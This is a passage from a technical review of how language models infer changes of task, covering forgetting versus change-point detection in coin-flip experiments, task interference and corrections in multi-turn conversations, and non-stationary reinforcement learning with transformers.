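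The abstract mentions a simulated agent task and prompts that correct the models' priors, but the paper contains no results for either.

### The dispute over attention

Gupta and colleagues found no link between attention and the quality of the prediction, although one would expect a model that discounts old flips to pay them less attention. They drew the middle flips of each sequence from one coin and the outer flips from another, then correlated the attention on each group with the position of the model's estimate within the exact posterior. The correlations were 0.02 and −0.03.

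Zhang and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B paid more attention to past evidence on the die task, it diverged less from the fitted filter (correlation −0.85). They call attention a primary modulator of the quality of inference. But they also write in the paper's introduction that inferential quality is "decoupled" from the raw size of attention scores, which would fit the coin result but not their own.

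The two correlations measure different things, so both could be right. The coin study compares sequences with each other and uses the posterior with γ = 1 as its standard, although its own fits show that the models depart from that posterior. Its measure also runs from 0 to 1, with the best estimates near the middle. If attention improved both estimates that were too high and those that were too low, the two effects would cancel in the correlation.

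The die study compares successive steps in a sequence. At later steps, the model has more past evidence to attend to, and its prior distorts its predictions less. Attention could therefore rise and divergence fall with position, even if neither affects the other. The result also comes from just one model, one task and the final layer.

An intervention is more informative than either correlation. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a record of 64 flips and blocked all positions after the record from attending to its first 48 flips. The record then had 34% of its usual effect on the prediction. Its weight, measured by the number of new flips needed to offset it, fell to 29% of its usual value. An ideal observer who kept 16 of the 64 flips would retain 25% of the weight. So being able to attend to the flips clearly matters, at least in this model, but the amount of attention a flip receives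 may still be a poor guide to how much it influences the answer.

### Why a single switch in the middle isn't enough

Imagine a predictor that never discounts anything. It holds on to an estimate of 0.75 until it detects the switch, then moves to 0.25 at once. If it has a 10% chance of detecting the switch at each flip, its average estimate after $k$ flips is

$$0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.9^k$$

This is exactly the average curve of a discounted predictor with γ = 0.9. Averaging over sequences therefore hides the difference between forgetting and detecting a change, even if the switch always comes at the same step.

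Estimates from individual sequences can distinguish forgetting from detecting a change, even when the averages match. Seven flips after the switch, both predictors average about 0.49. The discounted estimates have a standard deviation of roughly 0.10. The detecting predictor's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.25, because about half are still at 0.75 and the rest are at 0.25.

The stable stretch before the switch allows another check without new data. Under constant forgetting, γ is the same before and after the switch. A predictor with γ = 0.47 recovers within a flip or so, but its estimates before the switch fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with about 0.06 for a change-point predictor that has seen 50 stable flips. If γ is fitted separately to the stable stretch and to the first ten flips after the switch, a marked drop would count against constant forgetting,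 and equal values would count against detection.

### A longer stable stretch

The obvious variable for new experiments is the length of the first segment. The next table uses readings with a standard deviation of 1, as in the numerical task of Zhang and colleagues. The readings average 0 before the switch. To keep the calculation simple, every reading after the switch is exactly 2, the new mean. The change-point predictor has a hazard rate of 0.01, and its prior for a new segment's mean is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of about 10. The calculation ignores possible switches within the stable stretch. Each entry is the number of readings after the switch needed for the estimate to move halfway from the old mean to the new one.

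| Stable readings | Fixed task | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.98 | Change-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 7 | 25 | 4 |
| 200 | 200 | 7 | 34 | 4 |

This test can identify a fixed-task predictor. It can also show when forgetting has reached its limit, if the longest stretch is several times the effective memory. With stretches of 10 to 50 readings, a predictor with γ = 0.98 still looks much like one that forgets nothing. The table doesn't separate fast forgetting from detection, because both recover in a few readings however long the stretch is.

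Li and colleagues ran the closest existing version. They showed models a record of $n$ flips, from 8 to 64, and then 16 new flips on a separate line. From the effect of each part on the next prediction, they calculated the record's weight, which is the number of new flips it is worth. This is a ratio, so a model's general tendency to over- or underreact cancels out. For a fixed-task predictor the weight is $n$. With $m$ new flips, discounted counts give

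$$w = m\,\frac{\gamma^m\,(1-\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma^m}$$

which levels off as $n$ grows.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 flips had a weight of 17, hardly more than a record of 32. With γ = 0.96, the formula gives weights of 5, 9, 13 and 17 for records of 8, 16, 32 and 64 flips. Qwen3-8B's weights were between 3 and 7 at every length, which roughly agrees with γ = 0.91. The newer Qwen3.8-27B gave each record a weight equal to a third of its length. This looks more like a fixed-task predictor that counts each new flip three times than like forgetting.

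These figures are hard to reconcile with the coin study. Gupta and colleagues fitted a γ of 0.47 to the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and Li and colleagues also used the instruction-tuned version. With that γ, the old record should be worth less than a thousandth of a flip after 16 new flips, but Li and colleagues found it was worth 17 flips. So a fitted γ probably applies only to the model and prompt format it was fitted to.

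A second result of Li and colleagues supports this. When they put the same 16 flips at the end of the record's own line, the response was 0 for Llama, 0.08 for Qwen3-8B and 0.18 for Qwen3.8-27B, on a scale where 0 means that the new flips have no effect on the prediction and 1 means that the prediction follows them entirely. A fixed-task predictor would score 0.20, and a discounted one with γ = 0.96 would score 0.48. If the models gave new flips extra weight because they were recent, they should have done so here too. The line break and the words that introduced the new observations may have acted as a marker. A test of unmarked switches therefore has to keep the format constant across the switch.

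### A larger or smaller jump

Changing the size of the jump does separate forgetting from detection. A discounted estimate is a weighted average, so after a given number of readings it has covered the same share of a jump of any size, and so has a fixed-task estimate. A change-point predictor restarts only after a large surprise, so the share it covers depends on the size of the jump. The next table shows the share covered after 50 stable readings, with the same settings as before.

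| Predictor | Jump of 1 | Jump of 2 | Jump of 3 | Jump of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task, after one new reading | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Fixed task, after five | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Discounted (γ = 0.9), after one | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Discounted (γ = 0.9), after five | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Change-point, after one | 2% | 3% | 9% | 70% |
| Change-point, after five | 10% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

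Zhang and colleagues used only a jump of 4. At that size, a discounted predictor with γ = 0.3 and a change-point predictor both cover 70% of the distance after one reading, so testing a single jump size can't distinguish them. At a jump of 1, the discounted predictor would still cover 70%, but the change-point predictor would cover only 2%.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, also chose a jump of four standard deviations. They gave Llama-3.2-1B 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, then moved the mean to 700. The mean of the model's predicted distribution settled quickly, but the distribution's spread widened at the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

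Simple forgetting can produce the same wide spread as detecting a change and being uncertain about what comes next, because a weighted mixture of old and new numbers is broad. When the old numbers still have 5% of the weight, the mean is already 680, but the standard deviation is 133. At 1%, the mean is 696 and the standard deviation is 108. The spread therefore takes longer than the mean to settle, even with a single constant γ and no detection.

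Under constant discounting, though, the lag is fixed, and the mean takes about two-thirds as long to reach 680 as the standard deviation takes to fall to 108. If the model's mean settles within a few dozen tokens but its standard deviation takes 300, a single discount factor can't explain both. Measuring both times would make this experiment a much sharper test.

With coins, the range of probabilities limits the size of the jump, and a model may compress or exaggerate its probabilities near 0 and 1. In a version of the test that still works despite these distortions, the experimenter gives the model 64 flips with 25, 50 or 75% heads, then 16 flips with 75% heads, and records the predicted probability of heads. The change-point column below compares only two possible histories, no switch and a single switch after the first 64 flips, with a hazard rate of 0.01.

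| Heads in the first 64 flips | Fixed task | Discounted, γ = 0.96 | Change-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

For the first two predictors, fewer heads in the record always mean a lower prediction. In the last column, the prediction goes back up when the record drops from 50% to 25% heads. A record with 50% heads is still compatible with a single coin, but one with 25% heads conflicts so strongly with the new flips that the predictor mostly discards it. A distortion that preserves the order of probabilities can't produce this reversal.

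Li and colleagues' design already includes all three kinds of record, but their analysis fits a straight line through them, which would average out a reversal. Their prompt also calls the later flips "new observations of this coin", which implies that the coin has not changed. To test whether a model detects a switch, the prompt would have to leave open whether the coin is the same.

### Several switches, and outliers

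Measuring how recovery speed changes with the number of switches is a weak test of whether a model forgets or detects a change. If the segments are long enough, a discounted predictor and a change-point predictor with a fixed hazard rate each recover from later switches as fast as from the first. A change-point predictor that learns the hazard rate gets faster, but not by much. For example, suppose the first segment lasts 200 flips and a switch occurs every 20 flips after that. The estimated hazard rate is about 0.005 before the first switch and 0.018 before the fifth. If the coin alternates between 0.75 and 0.25 and the predictor knows both values, its average recovery shortens from about ten flips to seven. Detecting a difference this small in noisy predictions takes many sequences.

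Sarfati and colleagues tried several switches in one context and report "meta-in-context learning", meaning that the learning itself improves as the context goes on. A learned hazard rate would produce this improvement, but so would recall of an earlier distribution, if any distribution returned.

Several switches are more useful for testing anticipation. If the coin switches every 20 flips, a predictor that has learned the schedule starts to shift its prediction before the first contrary flip. Discounting can't do that at any γ, and neither can a change-point predictor with a constant hazard rate. A model might pass this test by copying what followed the same point in an earlier cycle, but that still requires more than forgetting.

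Outliers are an important control. According to *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026), Nassar and colleagues showed in 2019 that people's learning rate, the fraction of an error by which they correct their next prediction, rose with surprise in blocks with change points but fell as surprise increased in blocks with outliers.

The same design would work with language models. One context contains several lasting jumps, another contains the same number of isolated stray readings, and both end with the same stable stretch and one extreme reading. In both contexts, a discounted predictor with γ = 0.9 moves its prediction 10% of the way towards that reading, while a change-point predictor without a model of outliers moves most of the way. If a language model's prediction moves far in the first context and barely in the second, the model has used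 whether earlier surprises lasted, which neither a constant γ nor a fixed hazard rate can account for.

### Running totals and newer models

Some prompts make it impossible to test forgetting. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models see 100 flips of a coin with a constant bias, usually one per message. Every question about the next flip includes the total number of heads and tails so far. A model can ignore the individual flips and answer from these totals, which are exactly the numbers a predictor that assumes a constant bias would use. Changing the bias partway through wouldn't help, because 50 heads followed by 50 tails gives the same totals as the same flips in any other order.

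*BayesBench* is still useful for judging the coin study. Even with a constant bias and the totals in view, small models' estimates stayed too close to one half, and large models' estimates often went too far towards 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues conclude that agreement with the Bayesian posterior depends heavily on circumstances. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average gap from the exact prediction was 0.26 with one flip per message, 0.15 with ten and 0.18 with all hundred in one message. Changing only how the flips were grouped therefore shifted the gap by as much as 0.11, which is large enough to be mistaken for an effect of memory. *BayesBench* also asked each question twice, with the answer letters A and B swapped, and averaged the results. This removes a constant preference for one letter, so other tests that use lettered answers should do the same.

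The coin and die studies used models that are now old. Li and colleagues tested nine newer and larger open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, but did not change the coin. They asked the models for an estimate instead of reading the next-token probabilities. The models gave a record of 64 flips as much weight as 20 to 53 new flips, and larger models did no better. Qwen3.5-397B gave the record a weight of 20 when asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses and 27 when asked about the next toss, although the two questions have the same Bayesian answer.

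Three of the open models gave different results when allowed to reason first. They wrote down the counts, added the new flips and answered from the total, and 64 flips then had a weight of 58 to 67. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave the record a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a written summary of the counts only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record itself.

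A weight of 64 is correct if the coin never changes. After a real switch, the same counting would make a model adapt as slowly as the fixed-task predictor, unless it also checked whether the coin had changed. Testing this requires sampled answers, because a next-token probability taken before the reasoning would not reflect the count. The written reasoning might also help, since it may mention a possible change of coin before the model's estimate moves.

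## Conversations in which the user changes the request

Users usually say when they change a request, so the change is easier to notice than a silent change in a coin's bias. Deciding which earlier messages still count is harder. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) describes a request as a goal with a set of details, such as finding a restaurant in a given city for a given diet. The user can add a detail, replace one or move on to another goal. The table starts with the paper's restaurant example and adds an unrelated task and a withdrawn proposal.

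| The user's next message | What changes | Earlier evidence that should survive |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm vegan" | Nothing, but one more detail is known | All of it |
| "Make that Brooklyn" | One detail | All except the old location |
| "Now book a table" | The goal | The location, the diet and the restaurant found |
| "How do I fix a dripping tap?" | The goal and its details | Preferences about how to answer |
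| "Maybe Queens? No, stay with Brooklyn" | Nothing | All of it |

A user who adds a detail gives the model more information about the same task, so the fixed-task account still applies. Modeling actual changes to the request requires dividing the task into several parts, each with its own hazard rate.

### A soup recipe, then a running plan

Suppose a user asks for a lentil soup recipe for six people, as a short list with metric units. The assistant answers in paragraphs, and the user asks again for a short list. The next message is "Now a training plan for my first 10 km run". The soup and the number of people no longer matter, but the short list and the metric units probably still do. A model that carries everything over might write a plan for a group of six, while one that ignores the earlier requests might write four paragraphs with paces in minutes per mile.

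With invented numbers, say that a fifth of all users want short lists, and that this user's two requests have raised the probability to 0.96. If such a preference survives nine changes of subject in ten, and otherwise reverts to the average user's, its probability at the first message about running is

$$0.9 \times 0.96 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.88$$

A full reset returns the probability to 0.2, which adds an average of 1.6 bits of log loss for this one preference. Even if preferences persisted through only half of all changes of subject, the correct probability would be 0.58.

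### The 2024 study of task interference

Task interference is a loss of performance on a new task caused by an earlier task in the same conversation. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave models a history of solved examples from one task, usually six, followed by a single request from another. They wrote the correct answers into the history, so a model's own mistakes could not affect the results. The five datasets cover news summaries, questions about tweets, the sentiment of film reviews, and multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and on human aging. The study tested 15 switches between these datasets on four models that are now old, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

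It also defines a measure of sensitivity to the history:

$$\tau = E\left[\log \frac{P(r^* \mid u)}{P(r^* \mid u, h)}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the final request, $h$ is the history and $r^*$ is the answer the model gives to the request alone. A positive τ means that the history made this answer less probable. Computing τ doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a company could apply it to real conversations. But τ doesn't show whether the history made the model's answers worse or better. Llama's highest value, 31.5, came from algebra questions that followed other algebra questions, even though the task hadn't changed. For algebra questions that followed film reviews, the value was 9.9.

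Among the main results, average losses were largest on algebra. That test has only 99 questions, so the percentages represent very few answers.

| Model | Correct without history | Largest loss after a switch | Loss in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 14%, after tweets | about 4 |
| GPT-4 | 58 | 9%, after film reviews | about 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28 | 19%, after summaries | about 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 23%, after summaries | about 5 |

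Guessing would get about 25 right, so Mistral had no algebra ability to lose. A score on 99 such questions has a standard error of four or five, although using the same questions with and without a history removes some of that noise. GPT-3.5's loss on the larger aging test is more convincing. After questions about tweets, it lost 19 of its 147 correct answers, or 13%. Formatting errors may explain part of this loss, because GPT-3.5 tended to break the required answer format after a switch, and the study counts an answer it can't extract as wrong.

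Sentiment classification hardly suffered. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and old task, accuracy stayed within 3% of its value without a history. The exception was Llama, which lost 5% after algebra. Some switches even helped. GPT-4's score on tweet questions, for example, rose by 26% after film reviews. Looking for an explanation, Gupta and colleagues found no correlation with the length of the old answers and a weak one with how different the tasks were.

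### Separating the old task from everything else

A request that follows an old task has a longer context than the same request alone, and that context contains unrelated text. In a real conversation, the details may also be scattered over many messages. Each comparison below isolates a different factor.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No history, or a history of the old task | Everything the history does |
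| A history of the new task, or an equally long one of the old task | The switch, plus the loss of useful examples |
| Random conversation, or an equally long history of the old task | The old task itself |
| All details in one message, or spread over several | The spreading |
| A neutral clarification, or a correction in the same place | The correction |

Gupta and colleagues used the first comparison and, for two models, also tested a history of random exchanges that the models had generated themselves. The random history did not change accuracy on sentiment but affected accuracy on algebra, most of all for Llama. They still conclude that the change of task is the main cause of the losses. However, Llama's losses on algebra were among the largest, and the random-history control suggests that almost any history would have caused some loss there. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*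 (2025) also treats the effect of irrelevant text within a single prompt as separate from task interference.

*Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) uses the second comparison for six text and image tasks. With five earlier examples, four models scored 19 to 43% lower on image tasks after a text task than after examples of the image task itself. The loss on text tasks after an image task was only 1 to 8%. This baseline keeps the number of earlier turns constant, but a missed benefit then counts as a loss. For example, GPT-4's 26% gain on tweet questions becomes a loss of about 8% against this baseline, because earlier examples of tweet questions raised the same score by 36%. Image tasks may benefit more from examples than text tasks do, which would produce some of the asymmetry without any interference.

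### Details that arrive one at a time

Much of the performance loss in long conversations occurs without any change of task. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one per turn. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. Across six tasks and 15 models, the average score fell by 39%.

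With all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little. Length is also an unlikely cause, because two models that Laban and colleagues tested with different numbers of pieces already got lost with two. The best runs got only 16% worse, while the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Translation, where each turn added two more sentences, showed no loss, since the model could handle each turn separately.

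The main causes Laban and colleagues identify are that models answer too early and then rely too much on those answers. A Bayesian predictor wouldn't rely on its earlier answers this way. They come from messages already in the context, so they contain no new evidence about what the user wants and should leave the odds between tasks unchanged.

### Corrections and rejected proposals

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates corrections from these other effects using matched versions of 414 tasks in tool calls, code, databases and mathematics. In one task, a user who is buying four bags suggests buying two instead. The user then accepts the proposed change in half of the dialogues that contain one and rejects it in the other half. A control dialogue has two clarifying questions in the same place. The accuracies are averages over eight models.

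| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 91.7% |
| Revised task in one message | 90.9% |
| Original task over several turns | 55.4% |
| The same with two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| The same with an accepted change | 49.9% |
| The same with a rejected change | 47.4% |

Scores are 41 points lower when the revised task is given over a conversation with a correction than when it is given in one message. The correction itself accounts for only 1.1 of those points, and the rest comes from spreading out the details and from the extra conversation. Individual results can differ widely from these averages. One model's accuracy on code, for example, was 44% after an accepted change and 94% after a rejected one.

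A rejected change lowers scores by 3.6 points more than clarifying questions do, even though it leaves the task unchanged. Among the answers that went wrong only after a rejection, 60% contained the rejected content. After an accepted change, 31% of the new errors contained the old requirement. Chen and colleagues infer that models treat whatever was mentioned as in effect. This inference fits the data, but an answer can mention a rejected value without using it. *AFVE-Bench* (2026) studies a milder version of the problem, in which the model adopts a revision but its text still describes the abandoned version.

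Accuracy falls further as the rounds add up. In a test of four models, four rounds of proposal and rejection lowered accuracy by 21 points, while four rounds of clarification lowered it by 8.

### New goals and new topics

Tack and colleagues compare all three kinds of change on the same problems. They use a problem with a known answer as the last turn and invent earlier turns that lead up to it, so the original answer key still applies. A new goal always shares some details with the old one. These are GPT-5.5's accuracies when each kind of change occurs twice.

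| Conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99% | 80% | 65% |
| Two turns that add details | 96% | 76% | 46% |
| Two turns that correct details | 97% | 77% | 61% |
| Two changes of goal | 87.5% | 65% | 62% |

The three conversations have the same number of turns, so the number of turns does not explain the extra loss in mathematics and database queries. Tack and colleagues call the change of goal consistently the hardest, but on web search it lowered performance by only 3 points, compared with 19 for added details.

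They also asked GPT-5.1 after each turn of the mathematics conversations what the user currently wanted. It was right at least 96% of the time after the user had added or corrected two details, but only 82% of the time after the user had changed the goal twice. Some of the model's errors therefore come from misjudging what the user wanted.

In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined the openings of separate conversations to create changes between unrelated topics. At every user turn, they asked ten models whether the topic had changed and which earlier turns were still relevant. OpenAI's o3 recognised changes between sets of factual questions almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.97, but it scored 0.76 in casual chat. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.62 on the factual questions and still listed earlier turns as relevant at 88% of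 the topic changes.

This last measure counts every carried-over turn as an error. That is correct for their data, where the joined conversations are independent. In the soup dialogue, however, the measure would also penalize a model for remembering that the user likes short lists.

### Announcing the switch or starting afresh

A cue phrase makes a topic change easier to recognise. In casual chat, it raised Llama's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.77 and o3's from 0.76 to 0.86. But Llama still carried over earlier turns at 93% of the changes, compared with 95% without the cue. The conversations of Tack and colleagues also introduce each change with a phrase such as "Now let's think about this", and accuracy still fell. Even when the user announces a change, the old text stays in the context and continues to have an effect.

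Restating what still applies helps more than only announcing the change. On database queries where the goal changed twice, GPT-5.5 got 65% right when the user only announced the changes, 75% when every turn repeated the current goal and all its details, and 80% when it received the same request in a fresh context. With only 100 problems, the difference between 75% and 80% could be due to chance. Laban and colleagues found a larger difference with the older GPT-4o, which scored 77% when a final message repeated details spread across earlier messages and 93% when one message gave them all from the start. Without the repetition, it scored 59%.

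At least in small models, withdrawing a statement is less effective than deleting it. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer and then take it back. The test paired each of seven open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, with two sets of questions. A reset instruction, a retraction and a request to check the answer each restored the model's original behaviour in only two or three of the 14 pairs. A neutral summary of the conversation worked in 11, and a reconstruction of the facts in 12. Deleting the history worked in all 14, as expected, since the model then sees almost the same prompt as before the pressure began. The study tested false claims, and a finished task may be easier for a model to set aside.

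Removing the history also helps a newer model. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), GPT-5-mini solved 92% of 100 coding tasks with a reset context and 83% with the full conversation. The gap was 20 points on another set of tasks, but that exaggerates the benefit because those tasks were chosen because the model often failed them with the full conversation.

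Starting a fresh context loses everything the user doesn't repeat, including format preferences, details the new goal shares with the old one, and the old task itself, which the user may want to return to. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate all the requirements so far and taking the result to a new conversation. This keeps most of what matters if the summary is right, so the user should check it for withdrawn proposals and assumptions the model made.

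### What a switching model predicts

A switching model predicts that a marker speeds up recognition of a new task, which matches the results with cue phrases. It also predicts that a reliably marked switch to an unrelated task ends the old task's influence, apart from shared preferences, but Llama's carried-over turns show that this influence can persist after such a switch.

A switching model gives old details less weight because they may no longer apply. It can be fitted to the average loss from scattering details across turns, but not to how that loss varies with the number of pieces. Suppose that a task fails whenever the model wrongly treats the first detail as out of date. With six pieces, a loss of 39% then requires a hazard rate of about 0.09 per turn. At that rate, the loss should be only 9% with two pieces and should grow with each further piece. Laban and colleagues found instead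 that the number of pieces made little difference once there were two.

*SEQUOR* (2026) tests models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns in which they have to follow a user's constraints. When the user replaced the constraints partway through, accuracy returned to its initial level, as expected after a marked switch. But it then declined faster than it had before the change, which a model with independent segments doesn't predict.

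Some of the gains are easier to explain if a task is made of parts, such as a goal and an answer format, that can carry over separately. An old task should then help whenever its format suits the new one. Film reviews call for one-word answers, and tweet questions reward short ones. After film reviews, three of the four models in the 2024 study improved on tweet questions, by 8 to 26%. But algebra answers are just as short, and the best result after algebra was a gain of 4%, so format can't be the whole explanation.

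A switching model can rename the difference between text and image tasks but can't explain it. It could assign a lower hazard rate to switches from text to images than to switches in the other direction, but the only evidence for those rates would be the losses they are supposed to explain. A switching model doesn't explain the results for rejected proposals either. The model may have treated the proposal as a switch, but a filter that processed the rejection correctly would switch back.

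Recovery time would be a more demanding test, but these studies barely measure it. Gupta and colleagues and Kawarada and colleagues score only the first answer after the switch. Tack and colleagues looked further and found that accuracy was lower when more details or corrections followed a change of goal than immediately after the change. A switching filter predicts the opposite, since every message about the new goal is further evidence for that goal. But each of those messages also gave the model more to combine with the earlier details. Requests that repeat the new task without adding details, after old tasks of different lengths, would show whether, and how quickly, the old task's influence fades.

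## Agents whose subgoals or environment change

An agent gets much of its evidence only by acting, whereas an assistant receives a user's corrections whatever it does. If the agent never calls a tool, it gets no sign that the tool has changed. Its actions also become part of the context it reads at the next step, and it can mistake them for evidence about the task. But the agent doesn't have to infer a switch to a new subgoal when it makes that switch itself.

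### Trying an abandoned option again

Suppose an agent can search a code base by keyword or through an index. A keyword search saves it 6 minutes. An index search saves 9 minutes if the index is fresh and 2 minutes if it is stale, and the agent can tell which it is from a single index search. The index has a 1% chance per search of switching between fresh and stale.

The agent tries the index, finds it stale and goes back to keywords. From then on, it can't see whether anyone has refreshed the index. The transition step of the switching filter still raises the probability of a fresh index, from 0 to 0.17 after 20 searches and 0.43 after 100, but never above 0.5. Even at 0.5, an index search saves only 5.5 minutes on average. An agent that always picks the better option for the next search therefore never tries the index again, even though its beliefs are correct. The reverse problem doesn't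 arise, because an agent that was using the index would notice at the next search if it went stale.

A failed try of the index wastes 4 minutes, while a successful one saves 3 extra minutes on each of the next 100 or so searches. The table shows the average gain over keyword search alone if the agent tries the index at regular intervals and, when the index is fresh, keeps using it until it goes stale.

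| Searches from one try to the next | Average gain per search, in minutes |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 1.06 |
| 17 | 1.26 |
| 50 | 1.12 |
| 200 | 0.58 |
| Never tries again | 0 |

An agent that always knew the state of the index would gain 1.50 minutes. The best interval is 17 searches. If the hazard rate drops tenfold, to 0.001, the best interval only roughly triples, to about 50. An agent that treats the task as fixed in effect assumes a hazard rate of zero, so it never has a reason to try again.

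### Dynamic regret

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, regret means lost reward and not extra log loss. Static regret compares the agent with the best single option over the whole run. In the example, an agent that always searches by keyword has no static regret, because the index averages only 5.5 minutes. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best option at each moment:

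$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^* - r_t\right)$$

Here $r_t^*$ is the highest expected reward available in round $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward the agent gets. By this measure, the keyword-only agent loses 1.5 minutes per search, and the agent that tries the index on every 17th search loses 0.24 minutes.

In *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and colleagues train a transformer to imitate an algorithm that copes with change, then let it choose actions with its weights fixed. Their bound on its dynamic regret has one part for the limited training data, one for imperfect imitation and one for the algorithm itself. With enough data and a large enough network, only the last part matters. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is the smaller of these two quantities:

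$$\sqrt{J\,T} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{T} + \left(\Delta\, T^2\right)^{1/3}$$

$J$ is the number of segments and $\Delta$ is the total size of all changes in the reward function. With five segments in 1,000 rounds, $\sqrt{JT}$ is 71, or 0.07 per round. If the hazard rate is constant at $h$, the number of segments grows in proportion to $T$, and the regret per round settles near $\sqrt{h}$ rather than zero. The same rule holds in the search example, where lowering the hazard rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the smallest possible loss per search from 0.24 to 0.08 minutes, a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$.

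The imitated algorithm, MASTER, comes from Wei and Luo (2021). It repeatedly starts fresh copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, some for a few rounds and some for many. In a typical setting with a block of 1,024 rounds, it can start a 16-round copy at 64 points and does so at about eight of them. When several copies are running, the one with the shortest scheduled length chooses the action. A fresh copy has no old evidence, so it tries abandoned options again.

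MASTER also runs two tests for change. If a finished copy earned much more than the algorithm's optimistic estimate of the achievable reward, some option has probably improved. If rewards fall well short of those estimates on average, an option in use has probably worsened. In either case, MASTER discards everything and restarts.

### How much the result supports

The bound rests on two assumptions. First, while the environment changes little, the ordinary learning algorithm's optimistic estimates must stay above the best reward or only slightly below it, and the average amount by which they exceed the rewards received must shrink. Second, a transformer must be able to imitate the algorithm as closely as required, which earlier work had shown for two standard algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson sampling.

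The proof needs the trained network's choices to stay close to the algorithm's on every history. Chen and colleagues rely on a theorem for this, but it shows only that some transformer has this property, not that training produces one. Training fits the network to the histories in its data, and a network that then acts for itself can reach histories that the data did not contain. The proof also requires on the order of $T^3 \log T$ training examples. For 1,000 rounds that is about 7 billion multiplied by an unknown constant, while the experiments used 100,000 examples per training condition.

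The experiments used a 16-layer GPT-2. In each round, the model chose one of ten actions, each described by 32 numbers, and received a reward equal to a weighted sum of the chosen action's numbers plus noise. Chen and colleagues report that in two kinds of changing environment, the model matched or beat LinUCB and Thompson sampling, whether or not those algorithms were combined with MASTER.

In the milder kind, rewards were between 3 and 4 instead of between 0 and 1 during two stretches of about 50 rounds. If this rescaling affected all actions equally, the best action stayed the best throughout, and an agent could do well without noticing any change.

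In a harder and better test, the experimenters multiplied every reward by $\cos(2\pi b t)$, so the best action became the worst whenever the cosine changed sign. In training, this happened every 100, 50, 33 or 25 rounds, depending on $b$. The network did well with reversals every 28 rounds, which is within the training range, but lost its advantage with reversals every 20 rounds. Since the cosine always started at the same point, the network could have learned the four training schedules and followed the closest one, without detecting reversals from the rewards. Testing it with reversals at random times would rule this out.

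The comparison with MASTER may also be too easy. With the constants in the printed algorithm, the test for worsening rewards would trigger only if the average shortfall were at least 43 after 1,000 rounds, but the rewards in that experiment never exceeded 4. Unless the experiments used much smaller constants, MASTER could not have restarted.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use an example with two boxes to explain a different error. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one, so a model trained on the expert's behaviour learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it then treats this choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain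 that it has found the prize, although the probability is still one half.

The error lies in one factor of Bayes' rule. If an informed expert takes action $a$ and the outcome is $o$, the posterior for task $\tau$ is

$$p(\tau \mid a, o) \propto p(\tau)\; p(a \mid \tau)\; p(o \mid \tau, a)$$

If the agent chose the action itself, without knowing the task, the factor $p(a \mid \tau)$ has to go:

$$p(\tau \mid do(a), o) \propto p(\tau)\; p(o \mid \tau, a)$$

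The notation $do(a)$ marks the action as the agent's own intervention. The action still affects how to interpret the outcome, but the agent's choice of action is not evidence about the task.

Ortega and colleagues also simulate a choice among five options, where the best option succeeds with probability 0.75 and each of the others with 0.25. The expert picks the best option with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. The table shows how one try changes the odds that the chosen option, rather than a given other option, is the best.

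| Outcome | Correct update | Own choice counted as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Success | multiplied by 3 | multiplied by 18 |
| Failure | divided by 3 | multiplied by 2 |

In the last column, even a failure makes the agent more confident, because choosing the option multiplies the odds by 6 and the failure divides them by only 3. In the simulation, two of the three agents that made this error settled on a wrong option within twenty rounds. All three agents that left out the extra factor ended up choosing the best option most of the time.

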